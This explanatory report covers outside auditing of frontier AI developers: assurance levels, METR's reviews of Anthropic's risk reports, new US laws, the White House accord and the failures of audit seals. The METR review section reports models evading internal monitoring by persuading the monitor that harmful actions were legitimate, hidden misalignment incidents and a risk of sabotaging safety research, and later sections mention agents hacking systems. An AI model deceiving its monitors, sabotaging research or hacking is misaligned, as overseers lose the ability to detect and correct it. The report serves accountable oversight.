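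The developer might still have a second, more dangerous model that the AAL-2 auditor doesn't know about. An AAL-3 auditor would compare records of computing use with the known training runs, which should expose a large hidden run. To avoid detection, the developer would have to falsify the records or compromise the tools that produce them, so an AAL-4 auditor would inspect the hardware, take samples apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to staff who report unaccounted-for computing use. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to arms control and suggest that it could support an agreement between the United States and China.

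The labels can confuse readers who know accounting. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "limited assurance", but acknowledge that work at this level wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their summary describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, though elsewhere they call AAL-3 very difficult rather than infeasible. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

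Developers already allow some outside checks at roughly the lowest level. To evaluate Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before publication. This access resembles AAL-1, though METR doesn't use that label. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot METR ran on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot was closer to the whole-company view because it went beyond the products those companies sell.

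### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's own safety argument, which concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low as of 15 July 2026. In February, Anthropic had called the risk very low.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly and that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. It judged that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general was very unlikely, and that the expected harm from hidden misalignment that appeared only in certain situations was low. If something did go wrong, it argued, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. Anthropic also listed weaknesses in its evidence, including that models might recognise tests more often than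 it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of that report, and call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback and kept all its conclusions.

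The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its alignment training, which is meant to give models the intended aims. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan poses little danger even if it has bad aims and is poorly monitored, so Jurkovic and colleagues could accept the conclusion while criticising parts of the argument for it. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably detect a higher risk. The finding is therefore less reassuring about future models, which could be too capable for the same reasoning to apply.

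The fullest secondary account is in a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. It describes several specific criticisms:

- Anthropic used a benchmark of covert abilities to estimate whether a model could evade internal monitoring. METR considered it a poor substitute because it missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Later incidents showed models using such tactics.
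- Some incidents fitted a category of hidden misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which cast doubt on that whole part of the argument.
- The internal report contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring responded. After seeing them, METR judged the monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested, and thought there was a higher risk of models sabotaging safety research.

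METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items, have testers attack its monitoring system from end to end, and consider how AI could corrupt the company's own safety decisions. A buyer or regulator could later check whether Anthropic had followed this advice.

The review tested Anthropic's reasoning much more than its facts. If Anthropic had left an incident out of the internal report, METR would have had little chance of noticing. AAL-2 auditors would try to catch such omissions by sampling logs themselves and interviewing staff.

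METR had more access for a later review of a different section, on the risks of AI automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had publicly stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was worded less confidently, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was accurate on that figure, but readers were unlikely to guess from it that the speed-up was so close to 2.

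### What a SOC 2 auditor would have reported

A SOC 2 auditor examining Anthropic over the same months would have tested the controls over a named service, such as limits on who could access customers' data. The auditor's opinion would not have addressed the chance of a catastrophe, and models that Anthropic used only internally would probably have been out of scope.

Even if Anthropic had included its monitoring of internal models among the controls, an audit could have found no problems and still missed METR's main concern. The auditor might have confirmed that the monitor was switched on, picked 25 alerts and found that staff had investigated each one. But if a model had deceived the monitor into treating its actions as legitimate, there would have been no alert to sample. An auditor would need to understand how models deceive monitors to see that the control was poorly designed, and the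 current criteria don't require auditors to test whether a monitor can be deceived.

A SOC 2 auditor would have been better at other things than METR's reviewers, who read a document rather than checking the company's logs and settings. For example, if a SOC 2 examination had covered the feedback platforms, an auditor with no expertise in misalignment could have found that the bioweapon filters were missing by checking whether they were running. A developer audit would therefore benefit from accountants' methods, provided that the developer could not exclude its riskiest activities from the scope.

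### Comprehension audits

The approval records that accountants and AI auditors rely on may be worth less as evidence when AI does more of a developer's work. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised and approved the result. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

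In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, in which staff answer questions about their work without AI help. An independent auditor embedded in the company would pick a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training method or the conclusion of an experiment. The auditor would study it and then question the people responsible, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Each key aspect must be understood by at least one person in the group, but no one has to know everything.

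The group would need a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and the process that produced it. It would also need good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis behind them. It would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field understands, because nobody can yet explain that fully.

After a failure, the company would have to halt the work, and also hold any release that depended on it until the group fixed the problem. The group could appeal. After repeated failures, the company would suspend the unit's authority to release anything, withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Under AAL-2, auditors also interview staff, but they ask how decisions are made and do not test whether people understand the work.

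Some evidence supports the underlying worry. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned a new software library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those who didn't, and they weren't significantly faster on average. Bodkin and colleagues also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. Neither result shows how well staff at frontier developers understand their work, which is what the audits would measure.

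Comprehension audits would be useful for catching cases where nobody understood what they were approving, but passing one would not show that a model is safe. A team could explain its training method perfectly and still be surprised by the model it produced. The audits would also slow development, and a company racing its competitors may not accept that unless they accept it too.

### Cost, scarce experts and leaks

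Even an AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 or more, at least ten times the $30,000 that Openlayer gives near the top of its range for a first ISO/IEC 42001 audit. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies can save the expensive levels for the most serious risks and that automation may reduce the price, though they admit that auditors may spend the savings on more computing power for deeper checks. They also argue that one audit of a developer can serve many customers, who would otherwise each have to investigate the same model. The cost is still a problem if only some developers take part, because the careful ones would pay for audits while their rivals didn't. For the largest developers, a few million dollars a year is small compared with the cost of training a model.

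Finding enough qualified people may be harder. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Six people can't examine everything at a large developer. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it had 481 million transcripts to scan and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged.

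Brundage and colleagues accept that finding enough auditors is one of the most urgent problems. They suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for particular subjects, and that the field set up an accreditation programme with different grades. Some of this division of labour has begun. According to 春夏冬, the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report. SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Auditors can also use AI to search records, as Anthropic did, but they would have to check that their tools don't miss the same things as the developer's.

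Developers also worry that auditors will leak their secrets, especially since the same auditors work for their competitors. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work at the company's offices or on devices that it monitors, and that only some of them see the most sensitive material. Software can also let auditors run tests without copying the model. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Anthropic keeps its six METR evaluators separate from their colleagues and normally withholds details of its models' internal structure, which it considers easy to leak and seldom relevant to risk.

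METR's recent experience shows that the worry is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

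Protecting secrets can also make an audit much less useful to the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could describe the kinds of important evidence that were missing, so readers at least knew about the gap. But readers could not check METR's reasoning, and METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

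## What new laws and the White House accord ask of outside auditors

METR reviews Anthropic's safety arguments because Anthropic allows it to. In 2026 Illinois made outside audits mandatory for frontier developers, and six companies publicly promised the White House they would hire external auditors, although there was not yet an agreed way to audit such a company.

The case for requiring audits before a standard exists is that demand will produce one. Once developers have to buy audits, their auditors need criteria to judge them against, which gives accountants, testers and state agencies a reason to write a standard. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* presents this year's state laws as groundwork of this kind. The Coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the Illinois bill and testified on California's.

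Past experience gives some support to the argument that demand produces standards, though they may come late or from people who profit from them. Cloud customers wanted assurance about security long before the AICPA created SOC 2, and in the meantime companies advertised SAS 70 reports as seals of approval. The EU passed its AI Act before the supporting standards were ready, then postponed the main duties for high-risk systems when the standards were delayed. New York's hiring law got a quicker response, but the extra criteria that Lam and colleagues wrote for it came from a firm that sells the audits.

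### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), the president of OpenAI (Greg Brockman), and Elon Musk for xAI, though in December the White House named Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

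Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack into technical systems.
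- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The promise about hacking follows the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and a similar one that Meta disclosed. The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to unreleased models, which a SOC 2 report on a customer product would probably leave out.

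A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, adds that no public authority will receive the auditors' reports or be able to impose sanctions. An outsider has to do the assessment, so Görgen's further complaint that the accord hands audits to the companies' own boards is a little unfair, but the outsider reports to the board and the company does not promise to show anyone else the result.

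A company that falsely told customers it had met the accord could still, in principle, face a claim under consumer protection law. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and best practices, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. If they do write those standards, the companies under audit will have drafted the criteria themselves.

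### How closely the accord follows corporate practice

Large companies already divide responsibility for their controls in much the same way. In the usual arrangement, described in Governance Authority's glossary entry *Internal Control*, management designs and runs the controls, internal auditors evaluate them, and the board oversees both. Large listed companies in the United States must also have an external auditor give an opinion on their controls over financial reporting.

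| Layer in the accord | Nearest equivalent in a large listed US company | What the accord lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Controls over models | Management's controls over financial reporting | A recognised benchmark |
| Internal team | Internal audit | A rule that the team must be separate from the people whose work it checks |
| External auditor or evaluator | External auditor | A regulator that inspects the auditor's work |
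| Independent board committee | Audit committee | A rule that the committee, rather than management, hires the auditor and sets its pay |

The missing benchmark matters most to an auditor. Governance Authority's *Internal Control over Financial Reporting* notes that companies commonly judge their financial controls against recognised criteria such as the COSO framework, which SOC 2 also draws on. An auditor could use COSO to assess the general parts of the accord, such as whether the board committee is independent, whether staff can report problems to it, and whether anyone follows up. But COSO sets no standard for how often a monitor should catch a model that is trying to evade it.

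Financial controls also have a clearer target. If a company's controls over its accounts fail, the likely result is a misstatement, and accounting rules define what a correct statement would have been. There are no equivalent rules for a model's alignment, so two competent auditors could agree on all the facts about a monitoring system and still disagree about whether it is good enough.

### The deadlines of December 2026

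The administration set up the Super Intelligence Force to follow up on the accord. The task force started work in October with a 120-day time limit and told companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines. Semafor called the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

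Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

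The roadmaps will cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The companies will deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, which could help them agree on common standards.

Under these dates, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to apply. This could work well if the auditor uses January to point out where the draft standards are too vague to test. But if the auditor helps write the standards, it will later be judging its own work.

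The December statement also describes the auditor's job differently. In September the companies promised independent assessments of whether their controls were working. The White House now expects each company's external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. An assessor checks now and then that someone else's safeguard works, whereas a monitor watches how the model behaves, perhaps every day. An outside firm that did the daily monitoring would become one of the company's safeguards, and somebody else would have to assess it. The White House may have been summarising loosely, but a company drawing up a contract this month has to choose which job its auditor will do.

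### What the deadlines leave open

The companies can choose almost anyone as their auditor. Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI assurance, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Because the September text allows an "auditor or evaluator", one company could hire an accounting firm to inspect its records while another hired researchers to attack its models. Anthropic might argue that METR already fills the role. All the companies could meet the deadline, but a reader comparing the results would learn little about which company was safer.

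The companies also have no agreed criteria. An auditor assessing whether controls are "operating as intended" must judge each one against whatever the company intended. Suppose one developer intends its monitor to review every action by its internal agents within an hour, and another intends its monitor to review one action in a hundred, once a week. Both monitors could operate as intended, although the second would miss most break-ins. SOC 2 has the same weakness, since a company's own commitments help set the standard, but SOC 2 auditors must at least apply published criteria too.

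Even the accord's most specific promise, that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", must be defined more precisely before anyone can audit it. The company would have to decide whether a failed attempt or guessing a password on a test server counts as a violation, and how to treat an agent that misreads an instruction and opens the wrong customer's files. It would also need a complete record of what its agents did, because an auditor who sampled only from the transcripts in Anthropic's first search would have missed the fourth incident too.

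If the criteria are still too vague in January, an auditor from the accounting profession should decline to give an opinion on whether the controls are adequate. The auditor could carry out agreed-upon procedures instead. For example, it might insert records of 200 simulated break-ins into the monitoring system and report how many the system flagged, which would still be useful to the board.

Stan and Faisal both point out that no date has been set for finishing an audit. A SOC 2 timetable gives some idea of how long one might take. If the new internal standards took effect on 31 January 2027, an auditor could test how the controls worked over the following three months, the shortest period that arc42 gives for a Type 2 report. ANS's auditor signed its opinion about ten weeks after the audit period ended. At the same pace, the AI company's board would see an opinion in mid-July, more than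 five months after its committee was due to review compliance.

The committee could get an earlier result if an auditor gave an opinion on the design of the controls on a single date, as in a Type 1 report, or did a short technical evaluation at about the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels. Otherwise, at the January meeting the committee will have to rely mainly on what the company's own staff report. The meeting is also a softer commitment than the hiring deadline, because the White House wrote that the companies "will aim" to hold it.

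None of the published deadlines requires a company to release its auditor's report, or even a summary. A company could announce in January that it has hired an auditor and then say nothing more. If the aim is to give the public confidence, as the signatories wrote, publishing the auditor's name, the scope of the work and the date of its conclusions would be an easy first step.

### Illinois, California and Virginia

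The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year. It also sets rules for the auditor's access, record-keeping and publication of the results, so developers have less freedom to withhold unfavorable results than they do under the accord. The maker of the hiring software would not need an audit under this law unless it also trained frontier models.

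The auditor has a fairly definite subject, because the Act also requires each developer to write, publish and annually update a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, cybersecurity and internal governance. The developer must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new or modified frontier model, as well as summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments.

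An auditor could check some of this with ordinary methods, such as comparing two dates to see whether a transparency report came out before the model did. It would be harder to decide whether changes such as new instructions or tools make a model "modified".

The framework's contents are harder to audit because each developer writes its own. One developer might promise to test every new model for its ability to help build a biological weapon, and not to release any model that scores above a stated limit. An auditor could check whether it kept that promise. Another might promise only to "take appropriate measures" against biological risks, and it would be almost impossible to show that it had broken that promise. The more specific developer runs a greater risk of a bad audit, so annual audits could encourage vaguer frameworks unless somebody also judges whether each framework is good enough.

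California has passed two laws on outside auditors. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will bring together working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations, the outside bodies that check developers' safety and legal compliance. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

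The registry could affect many more firms than those that examine frontier developers. An accounting firm that tests AI controls for a SOC 2 report, a start-up that tests chatbots by attacking them and a certifier under ISO/IEC 42001 might all describe their work as AI auditing, and each will have to find out whether the law applies to it. Registration alone doesn't show that an auditor is competent, and whether buyers can infer anything from it about an auditor's skill or independence will depend largely on the standards that result from SB 813.

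Virginia has moved more cautiously. HB 797 directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how the state could license independent verification organizations through a new or existing agency, and to recommend legislation. HB 797 itself doesn't require anyone to get a licence or an audit. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

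These laws may affect one another. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so a firm that audits them for Illinois may have to register in California too. If California's working groups write good standards, Illinois auditors could adopt them without waiting for their own state to act. But if the states set conflicting rules on, say, what an auditor may publish, a developer could have to pay for several audits of the same safeguards.

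For now, state lawmakers are using the AI Risk Management Framework as a baseline. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published this voluntary framework in 2023 and is updating it. The Coalition calls it the only generally recognised framework of its kind, overlooking ISO/IEC 42001. The framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. An auditor could use it to look for missing processes, but not to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

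### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could replace this patchwork with one set of rules. The draft Great American AI Act has a part on independent verification, but as a draft it doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor, and its terms can still change. Accountants have had a mixed response to a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls it a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events.

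Germer's point about records applies to every scheme in this section. Suppose a developer decides in March to release a model despite a worrying test result, and an auditor arrives in November. If staff wrote down their reasons in March, the auditor can compare them with what the company knew at the time. If staff wait until November to explain the decision, they will already know that nothing went wrong, and the decision will probably look more careful than it was. A law could require such records now, before anyone has agreed on criteria for judging them.

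A federal audit requirement is uncertain. The accord allows for one, and its signatories have accepted that legislation may make sense. But Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, and the accord gives opponents of a law a reason to wait and see whether the voluntary audits work.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU already has binding rules for the most capable models, separate from its postponed rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

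The Act lets the provider do this testing itself. The stronger commitment to outside evaluation comes from the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign as one way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to testing it themselves. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the company searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic because few people can do the work, but it also means that companies can skip outside evaluation when evaluators are scarce.

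The signatory sends its results to the European Commission's AI Office, including any reports from outside evaluators. The public may see only a summary. Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the accord, a company that turned its auditor away would face pressure only from its own board and the public.

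An outside evaluation under the code is still narrower than an audit of the whole developer. The evaluator tests a model for particular dangers, such as helping with a biological attack, and doesn't have to check whether the board receives accurate reports or whether the company has disclosed every training run. By contrast, the accord's auditor looks at controls and might never test a model. Meta declined to sign the EU code in 2025 but signed the accord, so the two voluntary commitments don't cover the same companies.

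### Criteria an auditor could use today

An auditor starting work in December 2026 would find the most usable material in the Illinois Act and the EU code, because both require specific steps that leave evidence. Neither sets a general limit on how dangerous a model may be, and both largely let developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

| Instrument | What it does | Does it name criteria an auditor could use today? |
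|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies promise controls, an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator and a board committee | No; each company's minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires annual audits of frontier developers | In part: an auditor can check the duties to publish and update documents, but each developer writes its own framework |
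| California SB 813 | Sets up working groups on standards for verification organizations | No; the working groups have to write them |
| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register | No; it regulates who may audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of licensing for verification organizations | No |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Would add federal provisions on independent verification | No; a draft has no legal force |
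| EU AI Act and code of practice | Require evaluation of the most capable models, with outside evaluators for most models of companies that sign the code | In part: an auditor can check the steps in the code, but companies define acceptable risk |

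## The case that an AI audit seal would mislead

Once auditors start reporting on AI companies, the companies will want to advertise good results, and the easiest way is a seal, a mark that reduces an audit to a pass. Critics of seals expect customers to take the mark as proof that a product is safe, when it shows only that the company followed certain procedures. They also worry that careless companies have the most to gain from buying a seal, and that a standard written too early will make poor measures permanent. Their evidence comes mostly from older schemes, including SOC 2.

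### How SOC 2 reports became a commodity

Many companies treat a SOC 2 report as a seal, even though it lists failed tests. The Gartner analyst Jay Heiser made the same complaint about SAS 70 in 2010. In April 2026, Amato was still explaining to podcast listeners why a SOC 2 report is not a certification, in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*.

If a customer asks only whether a supplier has a report, the supplier has little reason to pay for a good one. Dozens of software vendors now serve this demand, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and some promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Most are not accounting firms and can't sign a report, so they send clients to accountants who can, often at small firms. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, which competes with the cheap providers, said of one kind of template report that any five are "all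 exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". The vendors argue that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient, and even their critics accept that software can save a lot of time collecting evidence.

The AICPA responded to the problem by changing its peer reviews, in which accountants inspect other firms' work. Under guidance from May 2026, a SOC 2 engagement is "nonconforming" if the auditor didn't design it around the client's own risks and so produced the same risk assessment, sample sizes and tests as for other clients. A reviewer often can't detect this from a single file, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). If a reviewer sees warning signs, such as an unreasonably short timetable, the review team should compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert*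 (2026) also covers the hours spent on SOC 2 work as a risk factor. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early and offer help.

A firm that fails may have to change its quality procedures or let an outsider review its finished work. That should discourage template reports, but by then customers may already have relied on them. Both Journal of Accountancy articles warn about deficient SOC 2 reports, but neither estimates how many there are.

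The most serious accusation concerns Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports. In March 2026 the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company faked evidence and wrote conclusions for auditors who rubber-stamped them. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, on a site that promotes a competitor, traces the claims to a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. Someone analysed 494 SOC 2 reports from the leak, and the drafts allegedly contained the auditors' conclusions in advance.

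Delve denies this. Its *Response to misleading claims* argues that overlap between reports is expected, that the templates come from auditors, and that Delve doesn't prescribe the final reports. It describes the company's ready-made policies and board minutes as starting points that customers must review and correct. Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* puts the company's valuation at $300 million and reports that several clients have announced that they are moving to rivals. This shows that those clients lost confidence in Delve, but not that it faked anything. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accounting commentator Blake Oliver found the allegations specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them.

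An investigator could settle much of the dispute by checking whether the auditors tested the controls before anyone wrote the conclusions. A customer who has only the finished report can't check this. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, argues that the allegations reveal a gap between what is documented and what a supplier does. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, urges company boards to question cheap reports from "audit mills". Suppliers would buy audits under an AI supplement to SOC 2 in the same market, and a templated report would be even harder to spot if few customers knew what a proper test of a model looks like.

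### Why careless companies may want a seal most

Suppose 80 of 100 AI suppliers are careful and 20 are careless. Half of the careful ones buy a seal, and the rest don't bother because customers already trust them. Fifteen of the careless ones buy it, since they have no other way to reassure anyone. Then 15 of the 55 suppliers with a seal are careless (27%), compared with 5 of the 45 without one (11%). A customer who chose a supplier because of its seal would be more than twice as likely to get a careless one as a customer who chose a supplier without a seal.

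By Bayes' theorem, a seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy companies are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Economists call it adverse selection when untrustworthy companies are the more likely holders. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested for this in two privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors.

Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, compared the members of each seal scheme with the rest of about half a million of the most popular websites. Edelman judged which sites were trustworthy using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave each web form a different email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs it found to check for spyware.

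| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal, the best-known one, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type. It also remained among sites with forms or downloads, which matters because the software has fewer chances to find a fault on a simple site.

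TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, and it rarely punished anyone. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. According to one source that Edelman cites, it revoked two certificates in ten years. In 2004 TRUSTe investigated Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

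TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12% of applicants on average did not earn a certificate and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's finding, because a certifier that turns away one applicant in eight can still have members that are worse than the average site if enough bad sites apply.

A better objection is that Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, judged TRUSTe on things it never promised to check. The rules for its privacy seal didn't prohibit bundling spyware or sending hundreds of emails. A site could obey every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests, so the study is a poor measure of whether members followed TRUSTe's rules. But visitors who saw the seal on a registration form wanted to know whether the site was safe to use, and SiteAdvisor's tests seem a fairer guide to that than TRUSTe's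 rules. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

A misleading seal could also leave people worse off than no seal. According to a passage quoted in Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008), misplaced trust may lead people to reveal information they would otherwise have kept private. Similarly, a company that buys an AI agent might give it access to payments because it is certified, when it would have kept an uncertified agent on a trial account.

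Edelman also found that the share of untrustworthy TRUSTe members grew from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The early members' reputation may have made the seal more attractive to worse sites that joined later. This evidence is weaker because Edelman had to judge past members by their current behaviour. Still, the well-known companies that first hold an AI certificate may be a poor guide to the companies that will hold it in five years.

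### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a summary of a hiring tool's yearly bias audit, but the tool doesn't have to pass and gets no seal. When the law took effect in July 2023, some news outlets nevertheless reported that companies would have to prove their software was free from racial and gender bias.

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to job seekers from 13. The paper explains why outsiders could not tell whether the remaining employers, more than nine in ten, had broken the law.

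Employers largely decide whether the law applies. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two hospitals use the same software to rank applicants. One gives the ranking 40% of the weight and an interview and references 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the ranking 30% and the interview 40%, and doesn't need an audit as long as it never lets the ranking overrule other conclusions. A missing audit might therefore mean that the employer broke the law, that it isn't covered, or that it uses no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An AI seal would have a similar problem if suppliers could choose which products count, as they can under AIUC-1.

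Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, some of them from software vendors. After hundreds of hours of searching they had 116 audits in 44 reports. Several had serious faults:

- Some auditors used invented test data. In at least one case they generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which reveals nothing about how the software treats real people.
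- Employers could rely on data pooled from other companies, so a reader often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit.
- In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing.

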